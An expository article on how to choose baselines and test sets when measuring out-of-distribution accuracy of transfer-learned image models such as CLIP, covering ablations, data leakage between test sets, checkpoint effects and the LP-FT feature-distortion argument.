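# Baselines for Out-of-Distribution Accuracy in Transfer Learning

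## What is compared, and why the baseline matters

In transfer learning, a machine-learning model is first trained on a large, general body of data (pretraining) and then trained further on a narrower task (adaptation). Labelled examples of the narrower task are usually scarce, and a model that starts from pretrained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) needs fewer of them and is often more accurate. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network. Pretraining on unlabelled photographs raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, from 94% to 98%.

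In an image classifier of this kind, most layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer, called the head, turns the features into one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The features come from pretraining, but the head usually has to be new because the new task has its own classes. Adaptation may change only the head or every layer.

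In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the adaptation data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different source for the same task. The two can differ widely. For example, a ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 98% of new CIFAR-10 images but only 82% of the images in STL, a separate collection with nearly the same classes.

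### CLIP and ImageNet

Much of the research on this gap adapts one model, CLIP, to one dataset, ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own text, and lowered it between each image and the other texts in the batch.

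A model with this training can classify pictures without any adaptation, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes each class name into a sentence, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector too, and the model predicts the class whose vector is most similar. In effect, the class vectors are a head built from names instead of labelled examples. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

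In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. They tested the model before and after this training, both on ImageNet and on five datasets that show ImageNet classes in other ways.

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | Photographs from the source of the adaptation data | 76.6 | 86.2 |
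| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected photographs, gathered much as the originals were | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, 200 classes | 89.0 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 60.9 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 69.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, 200 classes | 77.7 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five OOD sets | | 73.4 | 68.6 |

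Adaptation raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on average across the OOD sets. It helped on only one of them, ImageNet-V2, which is also the only one collected using ImageNet's own procedure. Radford and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern after training only a new head: accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, fell by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and fell slightly on average over seven shifted sets. They suggested that the gains from adaptation are concentrated close to the ImageNet distribution, but said they could not explain why. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) still uses this set-up, reporting results for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on the same five collections.

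Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is not strictly in-distribution (ID) for it. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the terms ID and OOD for this reason. The terms are still usable if they are defined relative to the adaptation data for every model in the comparison, including a model that was not trained on that data.

The loss is not inevitable. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, the merged model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the OOD sets, better than either parent on both counts. Several other families of method aim at the same result:

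- Frozen models keep the pretrained features as they are, either with a zero-shot head or with linear probing, which trains only a new head.
- Full fine-tuning trains all the weights, and the variant LP-FT does so only after linear probing has produced a reasonable head.
- Weight averaging merges the pretrained model with an adapted one, or several adapted models with each other.
- Continual learning methods aim to keep a model's old abilities while it learns something new.
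- Activation distillation trains a model to match the internal activations of a teacher, often its own pretrained version, whereas output distillation matches only the teacher's predictions.

### Natural shift, adversarial attack and detection

In work on transfer learning, "robust accuracy" generally means accuracy under natural distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and differ only in where they come from or what they depict. A shift is synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test the model, e.g., with noise, blur or simulated fog. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, they often found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic shifts to natural ones. Similarly, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal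 Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP generally fails to improve on standard ImageNet models except under natural shift.

An adversarial attack is an extreme synthetic shift in which an attacker computes a small change to the image that makes the model err. A separate literature uses "robust accuracy" only for accuracy under such attacks. For instance, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP has a clean accuracy of 67.4% on ImageNet and a robust accuracy of 3.8%.

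In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy under distribution shift and accuracy under attack on a single CLIP model. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, the zero-shot model scored 62.6%, the fully fine-tuned model 60.4% and the weight-averaged model 66.6%. Under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 parts in 255, all three scored zero. TeCoA, a method that trains CLIP on attacked images, scored 21.9% under attack but only 47.2% on the same sets without one. GRACE, the method that Chopra and colleagues propose, did better on both, with 26.0% and 63.1%, so the two goals are not entirely incompatible. But a high score on sketches doesn't show that a model resists attacks, so readers have to check which quantity a paper's "robust" column contains.

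Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging unfamiliar inputs, whereas OOD accuracy measures how often a model labels them correctly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish covariate shift, where known classes look different, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. OOD accuracy makes sense only under covariate shift, because a classifier of cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for an airplane.

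Detection papers sometimes use the terms the other way round. *COOkeD* (2025) counts restyled images of known classes as in-distribution, on the grounds that a classifier should be able to handle them. However, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some covariate shifts damage an image so badly that the classification task becomes ill-posed, and argues that a system should detect such inputs instead of generalising to them. The metric is usually the quickest way to recognise a detection study. These studies tend to report AUROC, which measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, rather than the share of correct labels.

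### What a baseline does

Saying that a method protects OOD accuracy means claiming that the method, and not something else, caused the higher accuracy. A baseline is a second method used to support that claim. It is run with the same pretrained model, adaptation data, test images and tuning effort, so that the supposed cause is the only remaining difference. The margin is the new method's OOD accuracy minus that of a named baseline.

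Radford and colleagues report that CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet without labelled examples, against 11.5% for the earlier system Visual N-Grams, but this comparison cannot show what caused the improvement. CLIP had ten times the training data, nearly 100 times the computation per prediction and probably over 1,000 times the training computation. It also used a type of network that did not exist when Visual N-Grams appeared. Radford and colleagues therefore warn against reading the gap as a comparison of methods. For a closer test, they trained a smaller CLIP model on the dataset that Visual N-Grams had used, though still with a different type of network. It matched the older system's accuracy within a day on one graphics processor.

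Even a well-controlled baseline can be used to answer only one question, which depends on whether the baseline is the starting model, the ordinary method or an ablated version of the new method. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, SAE-FT, with all three in one experiment. SAE-FT relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. While CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, a penalty discourages the activation of dictionary features that were inactive before fine-tuning. SAE-FT averaged 64.6% accuracy on four OOD sets (those in the table above, excluding ObjectNet).

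**The starting model** shows whether adaptation helped or harmed. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 59.5% on the four sets, so adaptation with SAE-FT added 5.1 points. Leaving this baseline out can hide the fact that doing nothing would have served the user better. In a test by Chopra and colleagues on a smaller CLIP model, averaged over shifted ImageNet sets and eight other datasets, GRACE scored 57.0% against 56.6% for full fine-tuning, which looks like a small gain. The untouched model scored 57.4%. (GRACE's main purpose is resistance to attack, so this is hardly a failure, but it is not an OOD gain over the starting model.)

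Comparison with **the ordinary method**, here full fine-tuning, shows whether the new method beats what a practitioner would otherwise do. In the SAE-FT comparison, full fine-tuning averaged 59.1%, 5.5 points below SAE-FT. That margin depends on how good the fine-tuning run was, and Morelli and colleagues took theirs from an earlier paper. Chopra and colleagues report full fine-tuning of a CLIP model of the same size, with the same 81.3% on ImageNet and nearly identical zero-shot scores. But their fine-tuned model scores 65.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 71.3% in Morelli and colleagues' paper, and 36.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 44.5%. It averages 54.5% over the four sets, so using it as the baseline would increase SAE-FT's margin to 10.1 points without any change to SAE-FT.

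**The ablated method** is the new method without its new ingredient, and it shows whether that ingredient is responsible for the gain. Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with a plain L2 penalty, which needs no autoencoder and discourages any change in the model's final image vectors, measured as squared distance. This replaces one penalty with another instead of removing it, but it serves the same purpose as an ablation. The plain penalty averaged 64.5%. SAE-FT's remaining margin of 0.1 points is no larger than the standard deviation over its three training runs.

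Nearly all of the 5.5 points seem to come from keeping CLIP's representations close to their pretrained state, and the dictionary adds almost nothing to accuracy on these sets. Morelli and colleagues concede that the gain over direct regularisation is marginal, and argue for their method mainly on the grounds of interpretability and finer control. The gain was larger on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which zero-shot CLIP does badly. SAE-FT had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6, against 34.7 for the plain penalty. The two methods tied at 42.8% on the satellite images of FMoW. The dictionary may help where the starting model is weak, but a single dataset is weak evidence for that.

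A method with several new parts needs an ablation for each. Chopra and colleagues first fine-tuned a model without either of GRACE's two additions, and it averaged 55.0% on OOD tests and 8.2% on their adversarial tests. Adding only the term that aligns features raised the OOD average to 56.5% and barely changed the adversarial score. Adding only the term that perturbs weights during training lowered the OOD average to 54.0% and raised the adversarial score to 22.2%. Comparing only the full GRACE method with ordinary fine-tuning would not have shown that the two terms change OOD accuracy in opposite directions. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) says that authors too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations, which obscures the source of the gain.

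Taori and colleagues proposed two measures of a method's robustness. Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes in a given starting model. Effective robustness is OOD accuracy beyond what one would expect from reference models with the same ID accuracy. The two can have opposite signs, as they do for CLIP after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowers CLIP's OOD accuracy, so its relative robustness is negative, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that fine-tuned CLIP models keep a significant part of their effective robustness, while models trained on ImageNet alone show none.

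## Choosing the pretrained model and the test sets

Relative and effective robustness both depend on the choice of pretrained model and test sets. If the pretrained model was trained on many sketches, a high score on sketches after adaptation means that the method preserved an ability the model already had, not that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Where the usual test sets come from

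Most comparisons use test sets that share ImageNet's classes but differ in how someone collected or altered the images.

| Test set | Construction | Images | Classes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Repeat of ImageNet's own collection procedure | 10,000 | 1,000 | Mild, mostly in difficulty |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 | Style |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Image searches for sketches of each class | 50,889 | 1,000 | Style |
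| ObjectNet | Crowdsourced photographs of objects in varied poses | 18,574 | 113 | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 7,500 | 200 | Difficulty, as judged by one model |
| ImageNet-C | Digital corruptions of ImageNet's validation images | 50,000 originals, 75 versions of each | 1,000 | Synthetic |

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2 to test whether classifiers would do equally well on a fresh sample from the same source. The team took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, though their ranking hardly changed. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies matched the original ones almost exactly. A gain on ImageNet-V2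 alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image.

ImageNet-Sketch comes from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). Its creators searched Google Images for "sketch of" plus each class name, restricted the search to black and white, and deleted wrong results by hand. For classes left with fewer than 50 images, they added flipped and rotated copies, so not all the images are independent.

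*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs downloaded from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. It discarded every image that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the correct class. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), pictures with several objects were also removed by hand. That ResNet-50 fails on the set by construction, and models that make similar errors are at a disadvantage.

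ImageNet-C is the only synthetic set in the table. *RobustART* (2021) describes it as applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption at five strengths. The corruptions are applied to ImageNet's validation images, on which most papers also report their ID accuracy.

The WILDS collection takes its distribution shifts from practical applications and is unrelated to ImageNet. In its wildlife set, iWildCam, the test photos come from cameras at locations missing from the training data. In its satellite set, FMoW, the test images were taken in later years than the training images.

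### Whether a test set is new to the pretrained model

These sets were designed to test models trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on web data, which may include images like those in the test sets, so researchers have asked whether its high OOD accuracy reflects generalisation or prior exposure.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible sources of CLIP's effective robustness: the amount of training data, its distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss used as CLIP's training objective. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

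To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained CLIP models on the images with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed the same trend, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes, using class names found in the captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. Changing the prompts or the contrastive loss also made little difference. This left the training distribution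 as the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but the experiments did not identify which property of the distribution mattered.

An obvious possible explanation for CLIP's out-of-distribution accuracy was overlap between its training data and the test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. It contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with a duplicate in LAION and 35% on those without any close counterpart.

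To test for causation, they removed the overlap and retrained. They started with a deduplicated LAION of about 200 million images plus ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that. The remaining data was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet was. Doing this for all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images.

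| Test set | Near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near duplicates in LAION-400M | CLIP accuracy before removal (%) | CLIP accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (validation) | 1,336 | 70 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 | 24 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 104 | 297 | 72.9 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 | 1,553 | 50.2 | 44.1 |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 5 | 23.3 | 22.2 |

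Accuracy fell noticeably only on the two rendition sets, and even there it stayed high. In a run that removed only the images close to ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP still scored 44.8% on that set, while a model trained on ImageNet alone with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance. They noted one limitation of the test, that deleting sketches of dogs left sketches of other animals in the training data.

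A year later, largely the same group closed this gap and reached a different conclusion. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that the earlier "cleaned" data contained about 11 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images that their classifier had confidently marked as natural, and compared it with CLIP trained on a random LAION sample of the same size. On five natural test sets, the natural-only model averaged 36.9% and the random-sample model 37.6%. On seven rendition sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they averaged 22.0% and 40.7% respectively. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions raised the first model's average on the rendition sets to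 40.5%.

The strict filter also removed ambiguous images, and the group didn't control which object classes remained, so renditions may not account for the whole difference. The largest of these training sets was also a seventh the size of OpenAI's. But the relative loss was stable between 4 million and 57 million images, and adding the renditions back restored the accuracy. The result applies only to renditions, because CLIP kept its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet without training on any.

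Later work also found some real generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches of selected classes. A model trained almost only on natural images reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%. A model also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. Even after varied training, models failed on very crude drawings.

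Synthetic sets have the same problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images in LAION with the kinds of noise and blur that ImageNet-C applies. Their replacement set, LAION-C, uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of others or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Its distance from LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, as measured by FID (a standard measure of distance between image collections) on CLIP features. Accuracy also varied far more between models on LAION-C than on older sets. LAION-C is a useful addition for web-trained models, but like ImageNet-C it is synthetic and made from ImageNet's validation images.

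Two methods that start from the same CLIP model have the same prior exposure, so comparing them is still fair. But on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the margin between them mostly measures how much of a pretrained ability survives adaptation, which probably favours methods that keep the model close to its starting point. Someone who expects images unlike anything in the pretraining data needs a different test, possibly iWildCam or FMoW, since a medium-sized CLIP model scores only 7.5% and 13.0% on them without adaptation. With starting scores this low, almost any adaptation will look like an OOD gain, so a method's margin over ordinary fine-tuning matters more on these test sets than its margin over the starting model.

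### Images that test sets share

Leakage can also occur between the adaptation data and the test sets. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on one ImageNet-related set at a time and tested them on the others. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the accuracy of a model pretrained on ImageNet rose from 79.2% to 99.8% on ImageNet's validation set. The model had trained on distorted copies of those images, with their labels, so the score measures memorization, and even linear probing reached 97.1%.

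The same leak affected ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, two OOD sets that are also computer-generated versions of the validation images. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 92.2% on ImageNet-Cartoon and from 39.1% to 70.2% on ImageNet-Drawing, but fell on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Hwang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.9 points over seven test sets for this run. The two leaked sets contribute 8.2 points to that average, so accuracy on the other five fell on average. A reader who saw only the seven-set average would conclude that training on corrupted images had made the model more robust.

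ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also overlap. Fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet-R raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 28.0% to 46.7%, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet-Sketch raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 38.0% to 59.1%. Hwang and colleagues point out that the sets share a style and some images. They didn't repeat the test without the shared images, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from leakage and how much from learning to recognize drawings.

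The common five-set average counts renditions twice because it includes both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A method that happens to preserve CLIP's knowledge of drawings therefore gets credit twice for largely the same success. This problem remains even when a team adapts its model only to ImageNet and neither set leaks into training.

### Why every method needs the same checkpoint

Two checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) with the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy under distribution shift. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list zero-shot results for two CLIP models of the same size, one trained by OpenAI on private data and one trained on LAION-400M. The OpenAI model scores 63.4% on ImageNet and the LAION model 62.9%, but the LAION model is 7.1 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 9.8 points lower on ImageNet-A. If a method started from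 one of these models and its baseline from the other, their accuracies could differ by this much before any fine-tuning.

Starting every method from the same checkpoint makes a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for that checkpoint. Hwang and colleagues found that the ranking of full fine-tuning and linear probing reversed when the pretraining data changed. With a model pretrained on ImageNet alone, full fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy by 1.3 points on average and linear probing raised it by 0.7. With a model of the same architecture pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion images, full fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy by 38.1 points and linear probing lowered it by only 2.0.

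One reason is that the LAION model started with higher accuracy on ImageNet-R, 68.8% compared with 38.0% for the ImageNet model. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the LAION model ended up below the ImageNet model after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues suspect the small size of the adaptation sets. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on only a few images per ImageNet class, its ID and OOD accuracy both collapsed, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't prevent this. They couldn't explain why large-scale pretraining makes models so fragile when fine-tuned on so little data. The far smaller loss that Wortsman and colleagues saw in CLIP came after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, so the description of any margin should include the amount of adaptation data.

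A checkpoint's name may not describe all of its training. The "LAION-2B" model in the main experiments had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet before the comparison began. Another model, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, beat it on ImageNet-C by 66.5% to 63.0% but was weaker on most other test sets. The ImageNet-21K model had been trained with random changes to brightness and contrast, which are among ImageNet-C's corruptions.

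### Tasks on which frozen features are enough

The choice of adaptation task can also hide differences between methods. If the pretrained features already suit the task, changing them will help little, and freezing them will look like an excellent way to avoid forgetting.

Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues found this problem in popular continual learning benchmarks (*Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, 2023). In Split CIFAR-100, a model learns the 100 classes of a small-image dataset in 10 or 20 successive groups, and its score is its average accuracy over all groups at the end. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained a separate head for each group. This model can't forget, because training a new head doesn't affect the earlier ones. It scored 79.5% with 10 groups and 86.2% with 20, while the best published results they cited were 63.3%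 and 73.7%.

Tuning the features as well added little. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than freezing, reaching 75.6% with 10 groups and 78.0% with 20. The best of the six tuned variants reached 83.3% with 10 groups and the best with 20 reached 87.0%, only 3.8 and 0.8 points above the frozen model. A new continual learning method could therefore beat the published record on this benchmark by a wide margin just by starting from a pretrained network, and there is hardly any room left to show that a method learns better features.

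Galashov and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark. Pretrained features usually still helped on tasks further from ImageNet. But when the task was to locate a simple shape in a computer-generated image, a network trained from scratch did better than the pretrained one.

### Checks before training

Most of these problems are visible before anyone adapts a whole model, and looking for them is cheap compared with repeating the experiments.

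- Record the checkpoint's full history, including its pretraining data, image augmentation and any intermediate fine-tuning. Load the same file for every method, and rerun a baseline if its published score comes from another checkpoint.
- Trace each test set back to its source images. If the adaptation data includes altered ImageNet validation images, leave out ImageNet accuracy and every other set made from those images.
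- Search for near duplicates between the adaptation data and each test set, and between the test sets themselves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a distance below 0.05 between CLIP image features as their criterion.
- Look for the test set's style in the pretraining data as well as for its individual images. Where that data is private, as OpenAI's is, assume that the model has seen sketches, paintings and common corruptions.
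- Run the untouched model on every test set. This gives the first baseline, and also shows where scores are already so high or so low that a margin will be hard to interpret.
- Train a head on the frozen features before paying for larger runs. If it already does about as well as the best tuned models, choose a harder adaptation task.
- Decide in advance how to group the test sets, and report renditions separately from natural photographs.

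## Frozen, linearly probed and fully fine-tuned models

Any comparison of transfer methods needs four baselines: the untouched model, a head trained on its frozen features, full fine-tuning, and LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning). The first two are also useful as checks that take little compute. All four use standard training code, though the experimenter still has to make some choices for each.

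- The zero-shot model needs no training. The only choice is the wording of the prompts. A model pretrained on images alone has no head built from class names, so its first baseline is a linear probe.
- For linear probing, the experimenter runs the training images through the frozen network, stores the features and fits a linear classifier to them. Kumar and colleagues use logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and choose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on held-out ID images.
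- Full fine-tuning trains a head together with every layer of the image encoder. The main choices are the learning rate, the length of training and the head's starting weights. Kumar and colleagues start from a random head, whereas Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, start from the zero-shot head.
- For LP-FT, the experimenter also has to divide the training between the linear probe and the fine-tuning that starts from its head. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage five epochs (passes through the training data) and ordinary fine-tuning ten, so both methods used the same computation.

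Kumar and colleagues argue that the starting weights of the head largely determine how much damage fine-tuning does.

### How a poor starting head distorts features

Their argument uses a network with only two linear layers. The first layer, a matrix B, turns an input x into features Bx. The head, a vector v, combines the features into a single output. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the training loss is the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖². Its gradient with respect to B is

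2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

This expression ends in X, so each training step can only add combinations of the training inputs to the rows of B. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0 and the features Bu never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in the directions that the training data cover but not in others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

They illustrate the consequence with a drawing of a case with two input coordinates and one feature. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 0.6x₁ + 0.45x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. The ideal head multiplies this feature by 0.75. All the training inputs lie along the first axis, so they contain no information about how x₂ affects the output.

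Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and fits the head v so that 0.8v = 0.6. This gives v = 0.75, which also happens to be correct for x₂.

Full fine-tuning from a head of zero changes both v and the feature's first weight, b, which starts at 0.8. If e = vb − 0.6 is the current error on the input (1, 0), then v changes at the rate −2eb and b at the rate −2ev. v² and b² therefore grow equally fast, so b² − v² keeps its starting value of 0.64. Training ends when vb = 0.6, and the only positive solution to both equations is b = 1 and v = 0.6. The feature's second weight stays at 0.6 because no training input involves x₂.

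| Method | Final feature | Final head | Output for (1, 0), ID | Output for (0, 1), OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | | | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Linear probing | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| LP-FT | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but full fine-tuning's output is 20% too low in the new direction because its head has adjusted to a feature that is stretched only along x₁. Stopping early would not help, since the OOD output rises steadily from 0 to 0.36 and never reaches the correct value of 0.45. LP-FT avoids the problem because it starts fine-tuning with a head of 0.75. The training error is already zero at that point, so fine-tuning does not change the weights.

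The example depends on the pretrained feature being right. If the correct output were 0.6x₁ + 0.36x₂, full fine-tuning would get both directions right and linear probing would be wrong on the second.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. When the features are good and the OOD data include directions outside the training data, the OOD error of full fine-tuning from a random or zero head stays above a lower bound throughout training. This bound grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one. As the pretrained features get closer to perfect, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does better on ID data if the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them, while no head trained on the frozen features can fit the data exactly.

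The proof for LP-FT is much weaker because it covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone already has zero error and fine-tuning afterwards changes nothing. Only experiments support LP-FT when the features are imperfect.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the three trained baselines on ten OOD datasets. Some shifts changed the style of the images, as in DomainNet, where the models trained on sketches and then classified photographs, paintings and clip art. Others changed the subtypes within a class. In Living-17, for instance, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, and the test images showed brown bears and polar bears. In this version of FMoW, the training images came from North America and the test images from Africa and Europe. They selected learning rates and stopping points using only ID data.

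| Adaptation and test data | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet (new styles) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW (new continents) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
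| ImageNet, mean of V2, R, Sketch and A | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| Average of all ten OOD sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average ID accuracy | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than linear probing on in-distribution (ID) data but 7 points less accurate on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone, by about 1 point ID and 10 points OOD.

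About 2.5 of those 10 points come from DomainNet, where full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on ID data (84.5% against 89.4%), so this dataset isn't a clean example of a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of around 20,000 images may have been too small. On ImageNet, they searched learning rates for LP-FT's second stage that were ten times lower than those for full fine-tuning, so the two methods differed in more than their starting head. They used random crops and flips only for full fine-tuning, but it did worse on both ID and OOD data without them.

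LP-FT has since become a common baseline in other settings. *BIRD* (2025), which proposes a distillation method, lists it alongside linear probing, full fine-tuning and a continual learning method. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) applies LP-FT to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and reports that LP-FT balances local adaptation and general knowledge better than the other methods it tested.

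### Is distortion the real cause?

Several measurements by Kumar and colleagues fit the theory. Even when they used the OOD test data to stop training at the point of highest OOD accuracy, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned in the same way. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten such comparisons, all except full fine-tuning on FMoW.

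However, the OOD features on Living-17 moved almost 90% as far as the ID features, while in the two-dimensional example they do not move at all. Real test images presumably share many directions with the training images, so the linear argument can only be part of the explanation.

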